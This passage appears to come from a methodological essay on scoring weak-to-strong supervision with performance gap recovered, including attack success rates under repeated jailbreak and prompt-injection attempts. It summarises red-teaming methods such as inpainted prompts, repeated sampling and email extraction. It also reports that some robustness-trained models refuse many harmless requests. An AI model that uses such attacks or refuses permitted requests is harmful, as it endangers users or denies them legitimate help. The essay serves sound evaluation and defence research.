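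A score above 100% is more informative when the gap is several points wide, as it was for the Llama models on PKU-SafeRLHF. Their gap was 3.36 points, nearly six standard errors, and the confidence set for naive training lies entirely above 100%, so the student did beat the ceiling. This is probably because the ceiling was weak. Here too, the large model trained on RAIL did much better than the ceiling, with 96.48% against 89.28%.

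Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report several such scores in mathematics. They used ready-made chat models as weak supervisors and had them answer each training question ten times. In the first stage, the student learned only from questions on which the supervisor's answers mostly agreed. In the second, the improved student answered the discarded questions. The researchers then added its consistent answers to the training set and trained the strong model afresh.

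| Models and test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.80 | 81.50 | 80.36 | 5.56 | 121% |
| Llama 3, competition mathematics (MATH) | 23.8 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 9.4 | 121% |
| Deepseek, competition mathematics (MATH) | 11.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 127% |

None of these denominators is close to zero. A PGR of 121% means that a student that gained 11.4 points finished two points above its ceiling. This is plausible because the student learned partly from a strong model's own answers, while the ceiling learned from the reference answers, which aren't necessarily better training data.

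The excess over 100% is less certain than the gap. Shi and colleagues worried that small gaps might make PGR unreliable on the 500-problem competition test, so they retested the Deepseek models on 5,000 problems. The supervisor scored 9.34%, the student 20.90% and the ceiling 20.12%, and PGR fell from 127% to 107%. They attribute the drop to the supervisor's lower score, but with that change alone PGR would still be 121%. The rest of the drop comes from the student scoring lower and the ceiling higher. Both changes would be expected if luck played some part in the first result, because the 127% came from the best of 20 filter settings on those 500 problems.

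Still, the retest changed this PGR by 20 percentage points, while one more or one fewer correct pair for the ceiling changed the Qwen score by thousands of points. The conclusion that the student roughly matched or slightly beat its ceiling held on a test ten times as large.

### Averaging, clipping and leaving pairs out

A study with several datasets usually reports an average, and when the gaps are small, the result can depend on how the average is calculated. When each Qwen model was tested on the harmlessness dataset it was trained on, the reference gaps were 0.92 points for Anthropic Harmless, 0.08 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 2.67 for RAIL.

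| Method | Gains on the three datasets | Mean PGR | Median PGR | Total gain / total gap | Mean PGR, clipped to 0–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.48, +0.82, −0.51 | 389% | 161% | 49% | 67% |
| Confidence-based | +0.05, +1.23, −0.82 | 504% | 5% | 13% | 35% |
| SEAM | −14.71, +3.36, −10.28 | 739% | −385% | −589% | 33% |
| ANCHOR | +1.48, +2.21, 0.00 | 974% | 161% | 101% | 67% |

ANCHOR recovered 974%, 161% or 101% of the gap, depending on the summary statistic. The mean is the least useful. The 4,200% from PKU-SafeRLHF outweighs everything else in it, so SEAM ranks second even though it lost 14.7 points on one dataset and 10.3 on another.

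More datasets would not necessarily make the mean more reliable because, as Franz points out, a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no expected value for the average to approach. In the extreme case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both centred on zero, the mean of many ratios is no more informative than any one of them. Trimming the most extreme ratios makes the average less erratic, but it did not remove the bias in Franz's simulations.

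The median limits the effect of a single extreme value, but with three datasets it discards most of the data, and it can't separate ANCHOR from naive training here. It can also mislead when there is no real gap. If the supervisor, student and ceiling are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, PGR is symmetric around 50%, because exchanging the supervisor and ceiling turns PGR into 1 − PGR and both versions are equally likely. Over many such datasets, the median would settle near 50%, as if the student had recovered half of a real gap.

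Dividing the total gain by the total gap avoids the tiny denominators. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) does this for a similar PGR, averaging the performance scores before taking the differences and the ratio, because individual PGRs were noisy and sometimes huge. The result is the average of the PGRs weighted by their gaps, so PKU-SafeRLHF gets a weight of only 2%.

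Totals can mislead because results on different tests can cancel out. The ANCHOR student recovered nothing on RAIL, where the gap was widest, and finished 2.13 points above the ceiling on PKU-SafeRLHF. These results roughly cancel, so ANCHOR's total of 101% makes it look as if the students matched their ceilings. Reversed gaps can also cancel positive ones. The PKU-trained Qwen models had gaps of 0.08, 0.95 and 0 points on the three harmlessness tests, and the HelpSteer3-trained models had a gap of −1.03 points on Anthropic Helpful, so the total gap is zero.

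Clipping replaces every negative PGR with 0 and every PGR above 100% with 100%. A student that lost 14.71 points then gets the same score as one that gained nothing. In the table, SEAM (33%) and confidence-based training (35%) score almost the same after clipping, although their average gains were −7.2 and +0.2 points. Clipping also hides real improvements beyond the ceiling. It doesn't protect against noise either. Three equally good models would again average 50%, because the clipped score would be 0 a third of the time, 100% a third of the time, and somewhere in between the rest of the time.

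Researchers could also leave out any pair of models with a small gap, but the result would then depend on the cut-off. If they require a gap of at least half a point, PKU-SafeRLHF drops out and ANCHOR's mean PGR is 80%. If they require a full point, only RAIL remains and ANCHOR's PGR is 0%. A one-point rule would also remove four of the six Qwen results on familiar data and none of the Llama results, so an average over both families would mostly describe Llama.

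A cut-off based on the measured gap introduces a further bias. A pair may pass because the ceiling scored too high by chance, which makes PGR too low, or because the supervisor scored too low by chance, which enlarges both the gain and the gap. On balance, these errors pull the PGRs of the pairs that pass towards 50%. Franz warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its confidence interval is bounded, the true confidence level of the reported intervals can be arbitrarily low. Choosing the pairs from separate data, before anyone sees the students' test scores, would remove this selection effect.

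A more basic objection to leaving pairs out when measuring attack resistance is that it removes exactly the cases where the ceiling is no harder to attack than the weak supervisor. These cases are worth knowing about because they show that true labels, used in this way, would not have helped.

### Raw gains and the split of the shortfall

Le and colleagues rely mainly on three measures that involve no division. Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain is the raw gain on the dataset the student learned from, and Absolute OOD Gain ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution) is the raw gain on an unfamiliar one. The Net Transfer Score starts from the gain on the unfamiliar dataset and subtracts any loss on the familiar one:

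Net Transfer Score = gain on the unfamiliar dataset − max(0, loss on the familiar dataset)

The HelpSteer3-trained Qwen student that used SEAM shows why the subtraction is useful. It gained 8.20 points on Anthropic Helpful, but on HelpSteer3 itself it scored 64.15%, 11.59 points below its supervisor's 75.74%. Its Net Transfer Score, the gain minus the loss, is −3.39. Its PGR is also negative, at −796%, but for an unrelated reason. Weighting the gain and the loss equally is a choice, and someone who will only use the model on unfamiliar prompts might not care about the loss.

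Raw gains are finite and have the right sign whatever the ceiling does. What they lack is any indication of how much improvement was possible. A gain of 1.5 points might be nearly all that the labels could offer or a small part of it. The researchers address this in an appendix by splitting each student's shortfall on an unfamiliar dataset into two differences. They start from a strong model trained on the true labels of the unfamiliar dataset, which I will call the target-trained model in the formula below, and compare it with the student by way of the ordinary ceiling:

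target-trained model − student = (target-trained model − ceiling) + (ceiling − student)

The difference between the target-trained model and the ceiling is the loss from transferring between datasets, even with true labels. The difference between the ceiling and the student is the further loss from weak labels. For the HelpSteer3-trained Qwen student that used ANCHOR, the scores on Anthropic Helpful were 71.31% (target-trained), 58.40% (ceiling) and 56.82% (student). Of the student's 14.49-point shortfall, true HelpSteer3 labels would not have fixed 12.91 points, and weak supervision caused the other 1.58. This split explains the shortfall far better than the student's PGR of +253%.

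Averaged over the 24 tests on unfamiliar data, training on true labels left a shortfall of 5.22 points. Training on weak labels increased the shortfall by 0.23 points with ANCHOR, 1.05 with confidence-based training, 1.15 with naive training and 2.83 with SEAM. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the change of dataset rather than from the weak labels.

Averaging differences is safer than averaging ratios, but it can still hide large variation between tests. ANCHOR's 0.23 is the mean of values between −5.24 and +4.75 points, and its students beat their ceilings in 11 of the 24 tests. On the harmlessness datasets alone, weak labels added 0.72 points with ANCHOR and 1.01 with naive training, so ANCHOR's advantage there is only about a third of its overall advantage. The 5.22-point average also includes four negative values, all from tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on other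 datasets did better than the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels.

The split carries over to attacks without difficulty:

student's ASR = ceiling's ASR + excess due to weak supervision

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 31% of requests against the weak supervisor, 34% against the student and 30% against the ceiling. PGR is 3 / (−1), or −300%. The split divides the student's 34% into 30% that would have succeeded even with true labels and an excess of 4 points. It doesn't use the weak supervisor's ASR, so it doesn't matter how close that is to the ceiling's. With 100 requests per model, the standard error of the excess is at most about 7 points if the results are independent, so the 4 points could be chance.

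This form measures the ceiling's failures relative to an ASR of zero. A study that also included a ceiling trained for robustness could split the 30% further, as Le and colleagues do with their target-trained models.

The excess should never appear without the ceiling's ASR next to it. In the earlier example with ASRs of 92%, 90% and 91%, the model gives harmful answers to nine requests in ten, yet its excess is −1 point, which would look excellent on its own. An ASR can't exceed 100%, so with a ceiling at 91% the excess can't be larger than 9 points, however bad the weak labels are. When the ceiling's ASR is this high, a small excess is weak evidence that the labels did no harm. A less persistent attacker might reveal a larger excess, because lower ASRs leave more room for the models to differ.

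## Robustness, fairness and privacy: which model should serve as the ceiling

A ceiling model is trained on true labels, but experimenters still have to choose the training method. Burns and colleagues generally used ordinary fine-tuning. In *Generalizing Trust* (January 2025), Martin Pawelczyk, Lillian Sun and colleagues instead used methods that directly target fairness, privacy or robustness. The two kinds of ceiling can score very differently under attack, so the same student can have a PGR of 200% against one and 40% against the other.

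### Four properties and three training regimes

In the main experiments, a model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million, both from Pythia, a family of open research models in many sizes. Each property had a regularizer, an addition to training that pushes the model towards the property but usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat.

| Property | Task | Score | Regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
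| Fairness | Predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year | Difference between the sexes in the share predicted to do so; lower is better | A penalty on predictions that vary with sex |
| Robustness to unfamiliar style | Judge the sentiment of restyled sentences, some with Shakespearean words | Accuracy | Random noise in the model's word representations |
| Adversarial robustness | Six language tasks with deliberately altered text | Accuracy on the altered text | Altered examples in the training data |
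| Privacy | Continue emails from the company Enron that were in the training data | Extraction rate, the share of the real continuation that the model reproduces; lower is better | A limit on each email's influence on training, plus noise |

The regularizer for adversarial robustness is a simple form of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them:

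training loss = (1 − λ) × loss on original text + λ × loss on altered text

With λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. As λ increased, accuracy on altered text rose until λ reached about 0.4 and then fell, while accuracy on original text fell throughout.

The comparison covered three regimes: no regularizer, a regularizer on the weak supervisor only, and a regularizer on both the weak supervisor and the student.

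To build the ceiling, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the strong model on true labels at several regularization strengths (λ). They plotted task accuracy against robustness, fairness or privacy and picked the model nearest the top right corner. For adversarial robustness, this gave λ = 0.3. No single setting was best on both axes, so the choice of trade-off is partly a matter of taste. They also compared the settings on the test data, so the chosen ceiling probably looks slightly better than it is, although they tuned the other models the same way.

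The robustness test is fairly mild. Five attack programs altered the texts in advance, for example by adding typos or swapping in similar words, and the training and test examples came from the same collection. Nobody adapted the attacks to these models, so 71% accuracy on altered text doesn't correspond to a 29% attack success rate against a chatbot.

### Testing the order instead of a ratio

The researchers check whether the models rank in the expected order, with the weak supervisor worst, the student in between and the ceiling best. They don't calculate PGR. For every property except privacy, they train two students, one by plain fine-tuning on weak labels and one with the auxiliary confidence loss, and both have to score between the weak supervisor and the ceiling.

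| Expected order? | No regularizer | Weak supervisor only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to unfamiliar style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Regularizing the weak supervisor raised its accuracy on altered text from 71% to 78%. Every student improved too, but they no longer beat their supervisor, so the table entry changes from "yes" to "no". The Tulsa pilot had the same problem with voting, though its baseline moved by 0.6 points rather than seven.

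With their own regularizer, the students pulled ahead again. This also happened with students of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but not when the supervisor had 70 million parameters instead of 14 million. On restyled sentences in the second regime, the supervisor scored 72% and both students scored 75%. Fairness improved by at most three points, although this cut unfairness by 60%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues don't explain why they test the order, but it suits their data. The differences are only a few points, so a ratio would be noisy. For privacy, the ceiling was no better than the weak supervisor, so PGR would be undefined or have a misleading sign, as in the earlier sign table. Testing the order doesn't require a wide gap, and the order stays the same under any rescaling that keeps better scores better, including the logarithms that changed the PGR in the toxicity example.

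However, the order doesn't show how large the differences are. If all four models were equally good and differed only by chance, both students would score between the supervisor and the ceiling one time in 12. For privacy, which has only one student, this would happen one time in six. Chance alone would produce about 1.25 "yes" entries in the table on average. The table has six, so the pattern is probably real, but any single "yes" is weak evidence without error bars.

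A student can also fail the test by scoring too far above its ceiling. The Qwen student that finished more than three points above its ceiling on PKU-SafeRLHF would get a "no", as would a student that fell below its supervisor. It would be better to report three comparisons separately (student with supervisor, student with ceiling, and ceiling with supervisor), each with a confidence interval.

Chatbot evaluations are also complicated by the need to judge which answers are harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking depended on how success was measured. An ordering test therefore needs a judge that has been checked against human decisions.

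### Why the privacy ceiling was no better

Without regularization, the weak supervisor's extraction rate was 18% and the student's was 45%. Regularizing the supervisor lowered its own rate to 14% but the student's only to 44%. The student had trained on a separate set of emails, which the supervisor's privacy protection didn't cover. When the student was regularized as well, its rate fell to 26%, still well above its supervisor's.

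Model size explains much of this. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger language models need to see a training example fewer times before they memorize it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a tenfold increase in model size raised memorization by 19 percentage points. Larger models are also better at guessing text they have never seen, so the researchers compared them with similarly sized GPT-2 models trained on other data. They concluded that the larger models really had memorized more.

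The strong Pythia model is about 29 times as large as the weak one. At 19 points per tenfold increase in size, that would add 28 points, and the unregularized student was 27 points above its supervisor. The close agreement is partly luck, since the two studies trained their models and measured memorization differently, but the estimate is about right.

A more persistent attacker would probably make the large model look even worse. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), attackers could extract 1.3% of the tested Enron passages from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters when it always chose the most likely next word, but up to 9% when they could sample repeatedly. The difference was greater for larger models.

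There is little reason to expect true labels to help with privacy. The true continuation of a private email is what an attacker wants to extract, so a model trained on it has more to leak. The comparison also uses one set of emails for the weak supervisor and the ceiling and another for the student, because each model can only leak what it has seen. A more natural reference would be a strong model that had never seen the emails. Its extraction rate would show how much of the text is predictable, and anything above that rate would be leakage.

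### The same student against different ceilings

True labels are at least meant to improve attack resistance, and evaluators have a real choice of ceiling. Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) is 70% against the weak supervisor and 50% against the student. A ceiling trained on true labels with the student's recipe has an ASR of 60%. Another strong model, which uses both true labels and adversarial training, has an ASR of 20%.

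PGR with the plain ceiling = (50 − 70) / (60 − 70) = 200%

PGR with the adversarially trained ceiling = (50 − 70) / (20 − 70) = 40%

Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions:

| Ceiling | How to build it | What PGR measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | True labels, same recipe as the student | What weak labels cost under that recipe |
| Robustness-trained | True labels plus adversarial training | How far the student has come towards a strong model trained to resist attack |
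| Best available | Whichever version of the strong model resists attack best, however developers trained it | How far the student has come towards the best robustness anyone has reached |

The 200% score means the student was harder to attack than the model trained on true labels, so the weak labels did no harm, but half of the attacks on the student still work. The 40% score gives a better idea of how much room for improvement remains. A researcher studying weak labels needs the plain ceiling, while a developer deciding whether to release the student would care more about the ceiling used for the 40% score.

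With both ceilings, we can extend the earlier split of the student's ASR:

50 = 20 + 40 − 10

Twenty points remain even after adversarial training with true labels. Adversarial training accounts for another 40 points in a model with true labels, and weak labels reduce performance by 10 points.

### How robust can a ceiling be?

A robustness-trained ceiling is useful only if adversarial training works on chatbots. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is encouraging, but the results depend heavily on the attack.

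*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with adversarially trained versions. For Zephyr-7B, an established method cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over four kinds of attack from 86% to 5%, and one newer variant cut it to zero. For Llama 2, the established method's released model had an average ASR of 11.25%, the same as the ordinary model. Using these two Llama 2 models as the reference models would give a gap of zero. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so even an ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7% for a given attack.

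Results differ under a wider range of attacks. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested models against five attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. One of these attacks, inpainting, starts from a harmful answer and has a second language model fill in a prompt that would lead to it. Inpainting succeeded on at least 75% of requests against every earlier defence. The paper's new method trains the model on prompts generated this way, and reduced the combined ASR to 36% for Llama 3 and 18% for Qwen2.5. Since the strongest attack in the test was also the one used in training, a different attack might well do better.

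In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. They trained on injections that another model had refined over 240 attempts, then tested with different attack methods and up to 800 attempts.

| ASR | Undefended | Earlier defences | New adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Llama3-8B, any of five attacks | 100% | 77–94% | 36% |
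| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B, any of five attacks | 100% | 75–93% | 18% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B, injected instructions | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B, agent tasks | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The last two rows are especially encouraging because the model's scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. They also show why fixed attacks are a poor way to choose a ceiling. Against fixed injections, the earlier defence in the third row looked nearly as good as the new one, with an ASR of 2.9% compared with 1.8%.

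*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar result at Google. Injections optimized against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. But when an attacker adapted to the newer model, one attack on a calendar tool succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on the older model. The two versions differ in more than adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Still, Gemini 2.5 would be a strong ceiling only if it were scored on the old attacks, since it barely resisted the new one.

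The best available ceiling also changes as the field progresses. Suppose a weak supervisor has an ASR of 100% on the tests by Hu and colleagues and a Llama 3 student has 80%. The student's PGR is 87% if the ceiling is the best earlier defence, which has an ASR of 77%, but only 31% if the ceiling is the new defence, which has an ASR of 36%. Reports of PGR against the best available model should therefore name the model and the attacks, or the number will soon be impossible to interpret.

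Adversarial training may also help large models more than small ones. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which included Pythia models, found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but that they needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. A ceiling trained without adversarial examples may therefore be little or no more robust than a small supervisor, while training both on the same adversarial examples could create a gap. Attackers still had the advantage at every model size in that study.

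Many of these models become more robust but also refuse more harmless requests. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) cut the average harmfulness of a Llama model's answers by 43% on kinds of attack that the model had not trained on, but the resulting model complied with only 44% of a set of benign look-alike prompts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one version of Llama 3 had an ASR of zero but succeeded on only 65% of harmless queries, while another had an ASR of 1.25% and succeeded on all of them. Choosing the ceiling by ASR alone would select the first model, although the second is more useful. Pawelczyk and colleagues were right to choose by trade-off, and for chatbots the trade-off should include refusals as well as accuracy.

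### Changing the labels and the method at once

The main objection to a robustness-trained ceiling is that it differs from the student in both its labels, which are true, and its training method. In the invented case, the student is 30 points easier to attack than the adversarially trained ceiling. Weak labels can't be the whole reason, because the plain model with true labels is even easier to attack, so it would be wrong to call the shortfall a failure of weak supervision.

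The obvious reply is to train the student with the same method as the ceiling. Pawelczyk and colleagues do this in their third regime. Burns and colleagues did much the same when they retrained their reward-model ceiling to match the student, and PGR still improved by about 10–20%, so the student had gained more than the ceiling had.

Pairing each kind of label with each method gives four strong models. The table adds one more invented number, an ASR of 35% for an adversarially trained student.

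| ASR | Weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50% | 60% |
| Adversarial training | 35% | 20% |

In this example, training on weak labels instead of true ones makes the model 10 points harder to attack under plain fine-tuning but 15 points easier to attack under adversarial training. Adversarial training removes 40 points with true labels and only 15 with weak ones. A researcher who trained only the plain student would never discover that the method works much better with good labels. The four-way comparison requires one more training run than using both ceilings, and it seems well worth doing.

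Keeping the supervision weak is harder. Adversarial training needs a judge to decide when an attack has succeeded, and Chen and colleagues used Gemini models both to write the attacks and to score them. If a strong model judges the attacks on the student, the student no longer depends on weak supervision alone. To avoid this, the weak supervisor would have to judge them, and it might miss the most effective attacks.

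The Pythia study kept its supervision weak by training the student on the weak supervisor's labels for the altered texts. Even the regularized supervisor mislabels about 22% of these texts. Its labels for the original versions would probably be more accurate, and the student could use them for both versions, since the alterations are supposed to preserve the meaning.

Developers can also use a small model as the target when they search for attacks. Chen and colleagues optimized their injections against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then reused them to train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without running a new search against it. The larger model was about as robust as the smaller one, with an ASR of 13.3% compared with 12.3% under the same attack.

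## Safety-trained models under repeated attack: how the score depends on the attack budget

Some attackers in the adversarial training studies had hundreds of attempts at each request. This budget affects PGR as well as ASR, and PGR can change a great deal while the models stay the same. In one simple case, a student recovers two-thirds of the gap against an attacker with one attempt, but less than 1% of it against an attacker with 1,000.

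### Low failure rates add up

Commercial AI models get much more safety training than the ceilings in weak-to-strong experiments, so their results are a fair indication of what good labels can achieve. Some developers publish ASRs at several attack budgets in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Most of these figures are for prompt injection. In the table below, the coding result for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Anthropic's November 2025 system card, and the benchmark result comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and the last three rows come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

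| Model | Test | ASR per attempt | ASR with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use through a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56% | 32.5% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
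| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable, but repeated attempts helped the attacker in every test. Opus 4.5 resisted more than 99% of single attempts in the coding test, but an attacker with 200 attempts got through in about one in six scenarios. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and every model failed at least once.

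Repeating a harmful request without changing it can be enough to make an attack succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, an open model from 2023. A language model with detailed scoring instructions judged the answers. No request succeeded when Llama 2 answered once, but half succeeded at least once when it answered each request 100 times. In an informal check by hand, the share after 100 answers was about 42%.

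These tests are harsher than most real attacks. Anthropic points out that its attackers practise on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection with every attempt. Models are also improving quickly. In the coding test, the ASR per attempt fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, both with extended thinking. But a ceiling as good as Opus 5 would still fail on a third of these scenarios against an attacker with 200 attempts.

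### The same models at different budgets

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

ASR after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In this example, the weak supervisor has a p of 2%, the student 1% and the ceiling 0.5%. Only the number of attempts changes.

| Attempts | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Reference gap (points) | PGR |
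|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 13.4 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | 39.4% | 47.3 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 77.8% | 22.0 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.996% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0.006 |

PGR falls because ASR can't exceed 100%. The attacker soon breaks nearly every request against the weak supervisor, then against the student. The student then has almost no advantage over its supervisor, while some requests still haven't been broken against the ceiling. At large budgets, PGR is approximately (0.99 / 0.995)^k, the student's chance of surviving k attempts divided by the ceiling's, which shrinks towards zero. Any student that is easier to attack than its ceiling will eventually have a PGR near zero if the attacker keeps going and no request is completely safe.

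The reference gap is only 1.5 points at one attempt, because all three models nearly always resist. It is widest at about 92 attempts and shrinks to 0.7 points at 1,000, because all three nearly always fail. With 100 test requests, neither of these small gaps would be distinguishable from chance. A very small or very large budget can therefore produce denominators as tiny as those of the Qwen reward models, even when the ceiling is four times as hard to break as the weak supervisor.

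### Scoring failures per attempt

We can remove the dependence on the budget, as long as the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, by scoring each model with a failure rate per attempt:

failure rate per attempt = −ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is almost the same as p. The three models score 0.0202, 0.0101 and 0.0050, so:

PGR = (0.0101 − 0.0202) / (0.0050 − 0.0202) = 0.67

The advantage of the logarithm is that an evaluator can recover the same rate from an ASR measured at any budget:

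failure rate per attempt = −ln(1 − ASR after k attempts) / k

For example, the student's ASR after 100 attempts is 63.4%. −ln(0.366) is 1.005, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0101 again. If all three models face the same budget k, dividing by k scales their values equally and cancels out of PGR. The repaired score is therefore 0.67 at 1, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

In practice, the repair fails at 1,000 attempts because the weak supervisor's survival rate is about two in a billion, and no test has enough requests to measure that. Its measured ASR would be 100%, which means a survival rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Even at 300 attempts, a test with 100 requests would have about an 80% chance of recording an ASR of 100% for the weak supervisor. The repair works only at budgets where each model survives on a reasonable number of requests.

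### When requests differ in difficulty

A more serious problem is that some requests are much easier to attack than others. The computer-use test for Opus 5 is an extreme case. With thinking enabled, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random over the scenarios, an attacker with 200 attempts at each would, by the formula, have broken about nine of them (66%).

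This error always makes the predicted ASR too high. For a given average success rate per attempt, the ASR after many attempts is highest when all requests are equally difficult, because only the first success on each request counts. For Opus 4.5 in the coding test, the formula predicts 75% after 200 attempts, but the measured figure was 17.5%. For the Gray Swan benchmark, it predicts 38% after 10 attempts, reasonably close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% after 100 attempts, compared with a measured 63%.

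As of December 2026, no study appears to have reported performance gap recovered (PGR) for attack success rate (ASR) under adaptive attack. We can still illustrate the calculation with Anthropic's measured ASRs, all with extended thinking and without extra safeguards. Opus 4.8 stands in for the weak supervisor, Opus 5 for the student and Sonnet 5 for the ceiling. The result doesn't measure weak supervision, because these are finished products rather than models from a weak-to-strong experiment.

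| Test and budget | Opus 4.8 ("weak supervisor") | Opus 5 ("student") | Sonnet 5 ("ceiling") | PGR | Repaired PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Coding, 200 attempts | 57.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Browser use, per attempt | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.93% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Browser use, 10 attempts | 62.8% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

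In the coding test, PGR falls from 0.96 to 0.63 as the budget grows:

PGR per attempt = (0.56 − 7.03) / (0.31 − 7.03) = 0.96

PGR over 200 attempts = (13 − 23) / (7 − 23) = 0.63

The second line uses the number of broken scenarios out of 40. Most of the fall comes from Opus 4.8. About 560 of the 8,000 attempts on it succeeded, but they were concentrated in 23 scenarios, so its ASR rose only eightfold between one attempt and 200, while the ASRs of the other two models rose more than fiftyfold. Taking logarithms corrects for the 100% limit but not for this concentration, so the repaired score still falls to 0.70.

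The PGR of 0.63 is a rough estimate. Opus 5 failed in six more scenarios than Sonnet 5, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. If Opus 5 had failed in one fewer scenario, PGR would have been 0.69.

In the browser test, PGR rises with the budget. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, four times as many as the 12 against Sonnet 5, but they were concentrated in 11 scenarios, compared with nine for Sonnet 5. A larger budget therefore doesn't have to lower an imperfect student's PGR, although the equal-difficulty calculation suggests that it always does.

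More attempts can change which model looks better. When Anthropic added a safeguard that checks incoming material for injections, Opus 5 failed on 0.18% of coding attempts and Sonnet 5 on 0.09%. But after 200 attempts, Opus 5 had failed in four scenarios and Sonnet 5 in five. PGR rises from 0.96 to 1.10, although the one-scenario difference could easily be chance.

With the strongest safeguards in the browser test, the reference gap almost vanishes because the models resist nearly all attacks. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted every attempt, and Opus 4.8 failed once in 1,290. Opus 5 gets a perfect PGR, but the denominator is a single successful attack.

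Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better model than the simple formula. They give each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. At large budgets, this leads to:

share of requests still unbroken after k attempts ≈ C × k^(−α)

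Here C and α are constants for a given attacker, model and grader. If α is 0.4, for example, about 76% of the requests that are still unbroken remain so after the number of attempts doubles. This decline is much slower than the simple formula predicts, because the easy requests are broken early and the hard ones remain.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR after 1,000. Their average error was 1.7 points, compared with 12 points for a method that applied the simple formula to each request separately. That method underestimates ASR because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

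Their result also shows what happens to the repaired PGR. Taking −ln of the unbroken share gives approximately α × ln k − ln C, so if the supervisor and ceiling have different values of α, the score slowly approaches:

(α of student − α of weak supervisor) / (α of ceiling − α of weak supervisor)

With one attempt, PGR compares the models' average failure rates, but with a very large attack budget, the repaired version compares how quickly attacks succeed on the requests where each model is hardest to break. A student could do well on one comparison and badly on the other, so no single failure rate per attempt can describe both.

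Even this model assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. An attacker who learns from failed attempts may do better on later ones, while one who keeps sending near-copies of a failed attempt gains less than the formula predicts. In either case, results from the first few attempts don't reliably predict the rest.

### The whole curve and the time to failure

The most informative alternative is to plot ASR at every budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) defines such a curve, with each attack limited to the same maximum number of calls to the model. Plotting curves for the weak supervisor, student and ceiling on one graph would show where the reference gap is wide enough for PGR to be meaningful and whether any curves cross. The curves require no extra attack runs if the evaluators have recorded the attempt on which the attack first succeeded for each request. However, a curve can't go in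 one column of a table.

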